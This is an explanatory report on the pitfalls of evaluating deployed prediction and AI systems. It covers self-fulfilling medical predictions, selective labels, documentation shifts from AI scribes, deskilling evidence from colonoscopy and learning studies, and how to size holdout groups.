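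Analysts could avoid the problem by modelling what staff did between the prediction and the outcome, if the hospital recorded it in enough detail. Data from earlier years can also help, but analysts must work out whether an old model has become inaccurate because patients changed or because doctors acted on its warnings. Updating the model without checking in effect assumes that patients changed. A more direct remedy is a holdout group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score.

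### Predictions that make themselves come true

When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors may reserve it for the patients most likely to do well rather than those at highest risk. A pessimistic prediction can then cause the outcome it predicts, because the patient goes without the treatment.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and keeps radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours because they live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

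Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. The centre has 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones, and it used to give them all radiotherapy. Six-month survival was 60% in the first group and 40% in the second. Radiotherapy doesn't affect survival in the first group, but without it survival in the second falls to 20%. The new policy therefore causes 200 extra deaths within six months.

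A common measure of accuracy is the **AUC**, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model's AUC rose from 0.60 before the change to 0.71 afterwards because the gap in survival between the two groups doubled. Anyone monitoring the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

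The paper proves when this can happen in a simple setting. Before the model arrived, the hospital treated either all of the patients or none of them. The model divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature, and the hospital then treats only one of the two groups. The size of each group stays the same. If the hospital treats the group with the better predicted outcome, and treatment does not harm either group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. The model is harmful if it leads the hospital to stop treating a group that benefits from treatment, or to start treating a group that treatment harms. So if the hospital used to treat everyone, and treatment helps everyone at least a little, a model that limits treatment to the group with the better predicted outcome is harmful even though its AUC holds steady or rises. The model's accuracy on past data does not affect this result. In the paper's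 numerical experiments, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even with moderate treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

In this setting, the direction of the change in AUC reveals whether the model did harm, but only to someone who also knows the old policy:

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
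|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Few hospitals have treated all or none of the patients in a group, and real models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore offer the table as a way to look for harm after a hospital has adopted a model without proper testing. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

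Checking calibration would give some warning in the cancer example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But it would also have flagged the model that prevented 200 complications. Another theorem in the paper shows that a model calibrated both before and after deployment either has not changed who gets treatment or has changed it only for patients to whom treatment makes no difference. A model that improves or worsens treatment decisions must therefore lose calibration for some patients.

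Retraining can remove even that warning. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the supplier retrains the model, and the prediction for similar patients falls to 0%, which matches the records. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital could not learn from these records that it would now save some of these patients, because none of them received it.

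As of 2025, official guidance did not yet reflect these results. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the American and European medicines regulators' documents on monitoring AI focused mostly on predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues wrote that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, did not require researchers to report how acting on a model's predictions might affect its later performance.

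### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the hospital examples, someone eventually learns what happened to every patient, but in other work the decision also determines whether anyone learns the outcome. **Selective labels** are outcomes that an organisation records only for cases where it made a particular decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

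Fraud detection has the same gap. Suppose a model selects 500 of the benefits office's 10,000 claims for investigation, and investigators find fraud in 200 of them.

| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not investigated | unknown | unknown | 9,500 |
| Total | unknown | unknown | 10,000 |

The office can calculate that 40% of the model's flags were right. It cannot calculate the miss rate, which is the share of all fraudulent claims that the model failed to flag. If m is the number of fraudulent claims among the 9,500, then

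miss rate = m ÷ (200 + m).

With 50 missed frauds the miss rate is 20%, and with 800 it is 80%. The records are consistent with any miss rate from 0% to 98%. Offices often treat every claim without a fraud finding as honest, which makes the miss rate zero by definition.

If the office finds more fraud than it did when caseworkers chose the claims, that would not prove that the model chooses better, because fraud may have become more common. Selective labels also affect comparisons between a new version of the model and the old one. A new version that flags different claims will pick many that nobody investigated, so the office has no outcomes on which to judge those choices. Any type of fraud that the old version never flagged will also be missing from the data used to train the new one.

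Investigating some unflagged claims at random would fill the gap. If investigators checked 500 of the 9,500 and found ten frauds, the office could estimate that about 190 were missed, a miss rate of 49%. Because ten is a small number, the plausible range would be roughly 30% to 60%. This method is not available for bail, because few courts would release defendants at random to see who returns for trial.

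*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called **contraction**, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Imagine that two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return, and the stricter judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. An analyst has the model rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and removes the ten riskiest. The court knows whether each of the 90 returned. If seven of the ten failed to return, only 11 of the remaining 80 did, so the model has done better than the stricter judge while releasing the same number.

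The comparison is fair only if the two judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, relied on the fact that courts assigned cases to judges nearly at random. In one of their simulations, following the algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These are estimates of what could happen if courts followed the algorithm, not of what judges would do with its advice. Judges may also care about things that the algorithm does not predict.

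Contraction lets the analyst test decisions stricter than the lenient judge's, but not more lenient ones. It also depends on people making different choices about similar cases, and an office removes those differences when it lets one model select every claim at one threshold. Researchers are developing other methods. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improves on the usual rules of thumb for selective labels and applies the new methods to a criminal justice case.

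### When the way of recording changes

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if staff have started recording them differently. A new system often comes with new forms. The office may drop a field that the software does not need, or start recording a late payslip as a "missing document" instead of an error. The recorded error rate then falls on the day the definition changes, although caseworkers make the same mistakes as before.

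Better detection has the opposite effect. In simple terms,

recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors that checkers find.

If 10% of payments are wrong and checkers find 60% of the errors, the recorded error rate is 6%. Suppose an AI system then reduces the true rate to 7.5% and also helps checkers find 80% of the errors. The recorded rate is still 6%, so the records don't show the improvement. If the system improved only the checking, the recorded rate would rise to 8% and the system would appear to have caused errors.

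Medical notes are changing in this way on a large scale, because many American doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two health systems in Massachusetts. The notes came from four groups of about equal size: visits with an AI scribe, visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits without a scribe in the year before. The researchers matched patients across the groups by age, sex, race and earlier diagnoses of depression. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to rate the psychiatric symptoms described in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas.

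| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the patient's depression questionnaire | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rating of negative emotions in the note | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Visits with a depression diagnosis code | 9% | 12% | 12% |

The three groups of patients were equally depressed according to their own questionnaire answers. Patients whose doctors used an AI scribe had the most symptoms in the text of their notes, in all six areas, but the least depression according to their diagnosis codes. An analyst studying how AI scribes affect mental health could therefore find harm, benefit or no difference, depending on which part of the record they used.

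Longer notes do not fully explain the higher ratings. AI-scribed notes were much longer than those written without a scribe, but human-scribed notes were the longest and had lower ratings. The study cannot prove that the AI scribes caused the differences, because neither doctors nor patients were randomly assigned and the researchers had no data on individual doctors. Despite the matching, somewhat fewer patients in the AI group had a depression code from the previous two years. After adjustment for earlier diagnoses and other characteristics, the odds of a depression diagnosis, antidepressant prescription or psychiatric referral were still 17% lower with an AI scribe than without any scribe in the same period.

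Other reports have found that recorded diagnoses rise with the use of AI scribes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, a paper on AI scribes and medical billing, cite a study at Texas Oncology where documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses that raise payments to private Medicare plans rose by 14% per visit, according to figures published by the scribe's supplier. Dai and colleagues note that such increases often reflect real conditions that busy doctors used to leave out. The new records may well be more accurate, but they are still not comparable with the old ones. Billing data are similarly ambiguous. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, found that AI scribes were associated with higher physician revenue, but could not tell whether doctors were providing more services or coding the same services differently.

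These changes also affect the statistical adjustments that analysts use to make groups comparable. Hospitals often compare actual deaths with the number expected from patients' recorded diagnoses. A hospital with 50 actual and 50 expected deaths has a ratio of 1. If an AI scribe adds diagnoses that raise the expected number to 60, the ratio falls to 0.83 and the hospital seems safer, although the same number of patients died. Since recorded diagnoses rose in some places and fell in others, no standard correction will work everywhere. An organisation can measure the shift in its own records by having people code a sample of cases by both the old and new methods.

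### Measuring accuracy with both arms of a trial

A randomised trial solves the problem of altered outcomes, because its control group shows what happens when nobody intervenes. An analyst can therefore measure a model's accuracy on the control group alone, but this wastes the data from everyone who received the intervention, often half of the participants or more. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, November 2025) presents a way to use both groups.

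Averaging the AUCs from the two groups gives a biased answer. Suppose a hospital phones patients after discharge to prevent readmissions. If the calls work, some patients whom a model rightly scored as high-risk will stay at home and look like false alarms. The size of the bias depends partly on how closely a model's scores track the effect of the calls on each patient, so it differs between models. The average can therefore rank a worse model above a better one.

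The new method, **nuisance parameter weighting**, reconstructs what the treated group would have looked like without treatment. It does this in two ways. One uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without a call. A patient with an estimated risk of 30% then counts as 0.3 of a readmitted patient and 0.7 of a patient who stayed at home. The other starts from what actually happened to the treated patients and corrects it for the estimated effect of a call on patients like them. The method averages the two resulting AUCs and combines them with the AUC from the control group:

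AUC = (1 − π) × AUC(control) + π × AUC(treated, reweighted),

where π is the probability that a patient was assigned to treatment.

The researchers tested the method on data from a trial of follow-up calls with 1,518 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than LACE, the index it already used. An analyst using only the control group needed a trial of more than 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while the new method needed about 200. The biased average also needed fewer patients, close to 500, so needing fewer patients does not prove that a method is accurate. Better evidence comes from simulated data, where the researchers knew the right answer. There the new method had smaller errors than the control-group method for most models, even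 when its estimates of risk and effect were poor.

The method assumes that patients received the intervention at random, and that the estimates of untreated risk and of the effect are unbiased. Chen and colleagues advise users to check the quality of those estimates first. The method measures how well a model predicts, which is useful for choosing between versions, but not how much good the model does. It also does not work on ordinary records from a hospital that phones every patient above a fixed risk score. Those records contain no high-risk patients who went without a call, so the hospital cannot use them to estimate such patients' untreated risk. It could pause the calls to find out, but it would then have to reassign the calling team or send them home.

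## Do staff lose the skill to work without the system?

Pausing a system shows how well people now perform without it, and they may perform worse than they did before it arrived. A fall in unaided performance after a period of working with a system is called **deskilling**. If people in the control group have lost skill, the system looks better than it would have in a comparison with the old process.

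The most closely studied example is colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found that a group of Polish doctors had an unaided detection rate of 28.4% before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

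Suppose that doctors using AI have a detection rate of 30%. The gain from AI is then 1.6 percentage points against the earlier unaided rate and 7.6 points against the later one. Write A for the rate with AI, U₀ for the unaided rate before it arrived and U₁ for the unaided rate now. Then

A − U₁ = (A − U₀) + (U₀ − U₁)

7.6 = 1.6 + 6.0.

A trial that began now would measure the switch-off effect, A − U₁. The never-adopted effect is A − U₀, assuming the old rate would have stayed at 28.4%. The 6.0-point difference between the two effects is the fall in unaided performance. If AI caused that fall, most of its apparent benefit would only offset the fall.

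### The Polish colonoscopy study

The four clinics in the Polish study introduced the software in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After that, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after its arrival, to give doctors time to get used to it. This left 1,443 unassisted examinations, 795 before and 648 after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

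The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Detection fell at all four clinics, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this is a before-and-after design with one period on each side, and other things changed at the same time:

- **Case mix.** The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The adjustment allows for both. It could not fully allow for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.
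- **A change in national policy.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.
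- **Season and trend.** The study compares one autumn with one winter, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from a seasonal difference or a decline that had already begun.
- **Who was still examined without AI.** In a commentary, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that it is unclear whether chance decided which of the later patients had an examination without AI. If staff could book patients who were more likely to have adenomas on AI days, the other days would have had fewer to find.

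The results from examinations with AI make the fall harder to interpret. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, which is 2.9 points above the unaided rate in the same months but 3.1 points below the unaided rate before doctors had the software. An analyst could therefore report that AI helped or that it did harm, depending on the comparison, although the difference from the earlier rate could be due to chance. Both later rates would be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors had become less attentive whether or not they were using AI.

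The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about a fifth matches the proportional drop in the detection rate, but it was not statistically significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effects on human judgement, repeats another objection from critics, who find the lack of significance hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The size of the drop weakens this objection. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a large change.

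Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma after decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. In a published letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less when a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. Either way, a control group made up of these doctors would perform below the old standard. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because doctors may regain attention faster than ability.

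Budzyń and colleagues argue that the same problem may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rate was 36.7% without AI and 44.7% with it. If every control group had been six points below its former level, the true gain would have been two points instead of eight. This is only a possibility, and as Zhou points out, one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's control group had already used AI.

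*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the evidence of lost skill as a "signal", meaning it comes from a single study or from designs open to confounding. The review does not include a larger Norwegian trial published in June 2026.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind, including adenomas)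 of 5 mm or more. The doctors estimated polyp size by eye.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues report the change from the first phase to the last as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. For the experienced doctors it was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that means anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. For the inexperienced doctors the ratio was 1.03, and the interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise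 of about seven. A lasting loss of six points looks unlikely in this trial, but a loss of three or four would fit the data. In the example above, where the never-adopted gain was 1.6 points, a loss of three or four points would roughly triple the apparent benefit of AI.

The fixed order of the phases is another weakness, because no parallel group of doctors worked without AI throughout. The inexperienced doctors' final-phase examinations came an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and beginners usually improve in that time. If practice alone would have raised their rate by four points, an unchanged rate would hide a four-point loss.

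Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the final phase (14, 17 and 25), so the other four supplied 420 of the group's 476. Those four had found polyps at a higher rate from the start, a combined 37.5% in the first phase against 24.7% for the other three. The group's apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% is almost entirely due to the four doctors' larger share of the examinations. Their own rate barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.8%. The rate for the other three fell to 18%, but 56 examinations are too few to show whether that was more than chance.

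The Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones, because the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. Spadaccini and colleagues note that much of AI's benefit comes from finding very small growths. If Norwegian doctors became worse at spotting polyps under 5 mm, the Norwegian trial would not have shown it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies: the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible but untested, because the Polish study did not follow doctors after a complete withdrawal and the Norwegian trial did not measure unaided performance during the AI phase. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI much, since they found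 no more polyps with it than without it.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software arrived and the best performers improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, so the study, like the Norwegian trial, has trouble separating the software's effect from other changes over time.

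### What does a withdrawal test measure?

A **withdrawal test** takes the system away for a period and measures performance without it, as the last phase of the Norwegian trial did. What it estimates depends on the comparison:

- Comparing people who have lost the system with colleagues who still use it gives the switch-off effect.
- Comparing people with their own baseline gives the change in their unaided performance, mixed with anything else that changed in the meantime.
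- Comparing former users with similar people who never had the system gives the effect of past use on unaided performance.

If the benefits office withdrew the system from a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers for a month, that half would make errors on 12% of claims and the other half on 6%. This switch-off effect of six points would not show how much the office gained by adopting the system, because some of it may come from staff having become worse at working without it. A neighbouring office that never bought the system could help to separate the two. If that office makes errors on 8% of similar claims, and the two offices would otherwise have performed alike, then adoption reduced errors by two points, and the other four reflect the first office's lost ability to work without the system.

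The length of the test also matters. The error rate might be 15% in the first week, while caseworkers look for old instructions, and 10% by the eighth. The first figure helps in planning for a short outage, and the second in deciding whether to give up the system permanently. An average over the eight weeks would hide the difference.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This would control for season and for the fixed order of the Norwegian phases. It would not fully control for changes in skill, because skill lost or regained in one period affects how doctors work in the next. If the system does help, withdrawing it also leaves patients or claimants worse off, and some staff may refuse to take part, as developers did in METR's second trial.

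Researchers can avoid some of these problems with a short experiment. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly gave some of 354 people an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. The AI group also skipped more of the final problems.

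Part of that gap arose because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment, the researchers screened 667 people with a test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The assistance lasted only about ten minutes and pay did not depend on correct answers, so the result is better evidence about missed practice and effort than about the loss of an established skill.

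### Skill lost and skill never acquired

Experienced caseworkers can lose a skill, while new ones who have always had the system may never acquire it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes skills people already have from skills they are still developing. A learner's unaided performance can rise during a year with AI and still end up lower than it would have been without AI. A before-and-after test would show the improvement, but detecting the shortfall would require a control group of learners without AI.

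In programming, the clearest evidence is about learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. They had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

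How developers used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. The four who left all the code to it averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But they chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has the same weakness, because participants decided for themselves whether to ask for AI help. Those who had asked later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not.

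Trials that randomly assign the type of assistance avoid this problem. Fan describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Compared with a control group, students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and had no detectable deficit in the exam. AI can also improve unaided performance. In a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, also described by Fan, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week.

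Evidence from other work is just as mixed:

- **Writing and consulting.** Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI improved people's posts and emails, but the improvement disappeared when they next wrote alone. Another study found the same for consultants doing data science, and compared AI to an "exoskeleton". In both cases people failed to gain a lasting skill, which is different from losing one.
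- **Customer support.** *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of support agents in which those who followed the AI's suggestions more often learned faster, even at times when the tool was unavailable. The agents chose how closely to follow it.
- **Medical imaging.** *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for staff who perform ultrasound scans, found no direct evidence of deskilling among them, but warns that trainees may never learn to work unaided. The better-known experiments in radiology test something else. In one mammography study cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. That measures how far people follow a faulty system, not how well they work without one.

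To estimate how it would perform if it had never adopted the system, an office needs to know whether its staff have lost the skill or never learned it. Suppose veterans handle half of its claims and newcomers handle the other half. Without the system, veterans now make errors on 10% of claims, up from 8% in the past, and newcomers on 14%, so the overall rate is 12%. The office can use the old 8% as a baseline for the veterans. The newcomers have no baseline, so the office needs to estimate how well they would have learned the job under the old process. It could do this from the records of earlier recruits at the same stage. If those recruits made errors on 10% of claims after a year, the old process with today's mix of staff would have had an error rate of about 9%, not 12%.

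### Does practice restore skill?

There is little direct evidence on how quickly people recover lost skills. The idea that doctors' detection rates return to normal after AI is removed comes from comparing the Polish and Norwegian studies, which differ in many other ways. Skill loss is also not inevitable. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI and no worse afterwards. It also cautions that worse unaided performance in other brief experiments does not establish lasting loss.

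Aviation has a longer record. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots used to automation largely kept their manual control skills but became worse at tracking the state of the flight, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. An office that tests only whether caseworkers can still add up a payslip could miss a decline in their ability to spot a suspicious one. The review recommends regular unaided practice, modelled on pilots' recurrent manual training.

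Van de Sande and colleagues propose the same for medicine, with scheduled periods when the AI is off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Neither colonoscopy study tested whether such sessions preserve skill. Even if the sessions don't preserve skill, the audits would provide a running record of U₁, the unaided rate. If the practice works, staff who practise regularly will perform closer to the old standard, so the switch-off effect will be smaller in their office than in one where nobody works without the system.

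## What can a holdout group show, and what does it cost?

A **holdout group** is a control group, usually chosen at random, that an organisation keeps after an AI system goes live for everyone else. The benefits office could send 95% of its claims through the system and have caseworkers decide the other 5% without it.

Organisations keep holdout groups to estimate the system's effect, by comparing outcomes for the holdout group with outcomes where the system is used. They also keep them to collect records that the system has not influenced, so that a supplier can retrain the model without the distortions caused by training on data the system has affected.

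### Setting up a holdout

The office first has to choose whether to randomly assign single claims, caseworkers, whole sites or slots of time. Assigning single claims gives the most information for a given number of claims. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital alert that automatically randomises individual patients who have a positive antibody test, so that researchers can learn whether a model that predicts autoimmune disease speeds up diagnosis.

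The drawback is contamination. A caseworker who handles claims both with and without the system may learn from its flags what to look for, and then look for it in the held-out claims too. Assigning each caseworker or site to only one group limits this, but requires more claims.

Time slots suit systems that share out a limited resource. If a ride-hailing company used a new matching system for half of its passengers, those passengers might take drivers away from the other half, who would then wait longer than if the new system did not exist. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) warns that the bias from such interference can be as large as the effect itself, and suggests alternating between the systems over time if the market is stable. In a trial reported in *EXHOLD* (2026), the ride-hailing company DiDi switched between its new and previous matching systems in 30-minute windows. Time slots would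 work badly for the benefits office, where a claim can take weeks and caseworkers carry habits from one day to the next.

A computer should randomly assign each claim to a group after it arrives, so that nobody can steer difficult claims towards one group. The office then hides the system's output for held-out claims, but it can still run the system on them in the background. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, hospital software prompted doctors to reconsider certain drugs for patients with acute kidney injury. For patients in the control group, the software logged the alert without showing it to anyone. Researchers could therefore compare the patients in each group who triggered an alert.

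The office has to measure outcomes the same way for both groups, ideally by having someone recheck a sample of claims without knowing which group they came from. Each claim should count in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if a caseworker broke the rules by looking at the system's output. Moving such claims to the other group would undo the random assignment.

The office also has to decide how long anyone stays in the holdout. Rotating membership spreads the burden, so no claimant goes without the system year after year. But an effect that takes two years to develop will not appear among people who spend only three months in the holdout. Rotating caseworkers raises a further problem, because those who have used the system for a year bring its lessons into the holdout and may have lost some skill.

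### How many cases must go without the system?

The size of a holdout depends on the smallest effect that the office wants to be able to detect. Write p₀ for the error rate without the system and p₁ for the rate with it. If the two groups are equal in size, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms: if the system has no effect, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists. For a fall in errors from 8% to 6%, the calculation is

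7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 2,550 claims per group.

Few managers would withhold a working system from half of their claims for long. A smaller holdout means that fewer claimants go without the system, but the answer takes longer to arrive. For an office that decides 10,000 claims a year, the options are roughly these:

| Share of claims held out | Claims needed in total | Claims held out | Extra errors | Time needed |
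|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,100 | 2,550 | 51 | 6 months |
| 20% | 8,600 | 1,720 | 34 | 10 months |
| 5% | 30,000 | 1,500 | 30 | 3 years |

The holdout leads to two extra errors for every 100 claims in it. Cutting it from 20% to 5% of claims avoids only four extra errors in total and delays the result by more than two years. However many claims go through the system, the holdout needs at least 1,440 claims, because chance variation within it limits the precision of the result. If the office kept a 5% holdout for one year, it would have 500 held-out claims and only about a 37% chance of detecting the effect.

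Detecting rare harms takes far more claims. Suppose the system raises the rate at which the office mistakenly stops payments to people entitled to them from 0.2% to 0.3%. Detecting that rise takes about 39,000 claims in each of two equal groups, or nearly eight years of this office's work. With a 5% holdout, it would take about 340,000 claims in total. A national agency could manage that, but a single office would have to pool its data with others that use the same system. Finding no rare harm with a small holdout is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

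All these figures apply when the office randomly assigns individual claims. If it randomly assigns caseworkers instead, each claim adds less information, because the results of one person's claims tend to reflect that person's strengths and weaknesses. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims per caseworker and r measures how similar the results are across one caseworker's claims. With 100 claims per caseworker and an r of 0.02, the factor is about three, so the office would need about 7,600 claims per group, the work of 76 caseworkers.

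Logging the hidden flags lets the office compare only flagged claims, which can considerably reduce the number of claims it needs. Suppose the system flags 1,000 of every 10,000 claims, 400 of the flagged claims contain an error, and caseworkers who see the flags correct half of those errors. Among flagged claims, the final error rate is 40% in the holdout and 20% with the system. The office can detect that difference with about 80 flagged claims per group, so each group needs about 800 claims in total instead of 2,550. But this comparison leaves out any effect on unflagged claims, which caseworkers may check less carefully once they trust the system.

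### Clean data for retraining

A holdout for retraining has a different best size, because its benefit goes mainly to people who come later. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, look for the size that minimises total harm. Suppose a hospital sees N patients between one update and the next, and holds out n of them. Let k₁ be the average harm to a patient whose doctor has no risk score, and k₂(n) the average harm to a patient whose doctor uses a score trained on n held-out patients. Then

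total harm = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Holding out more patients increases the first term, because more of them go without a score. It also reduces k₂(n), because there is more data to train the next model. As the holdout grows, each additional patient reduces k₂(n) by less, so at some point the reduction no longer outweighs the increase in the first term.

In a simple case, the best size has a formula. Count only the harm above what a perfect score would leave, and suppose that this excess is k for each held-out patient and c/n for each of the others. Total harm is then smallest at

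n = √(cN ÷ k).

A health service with four times as many patients therefore needs a holdout only twice as large, and the share of patients who go without a score falls as the population grows.

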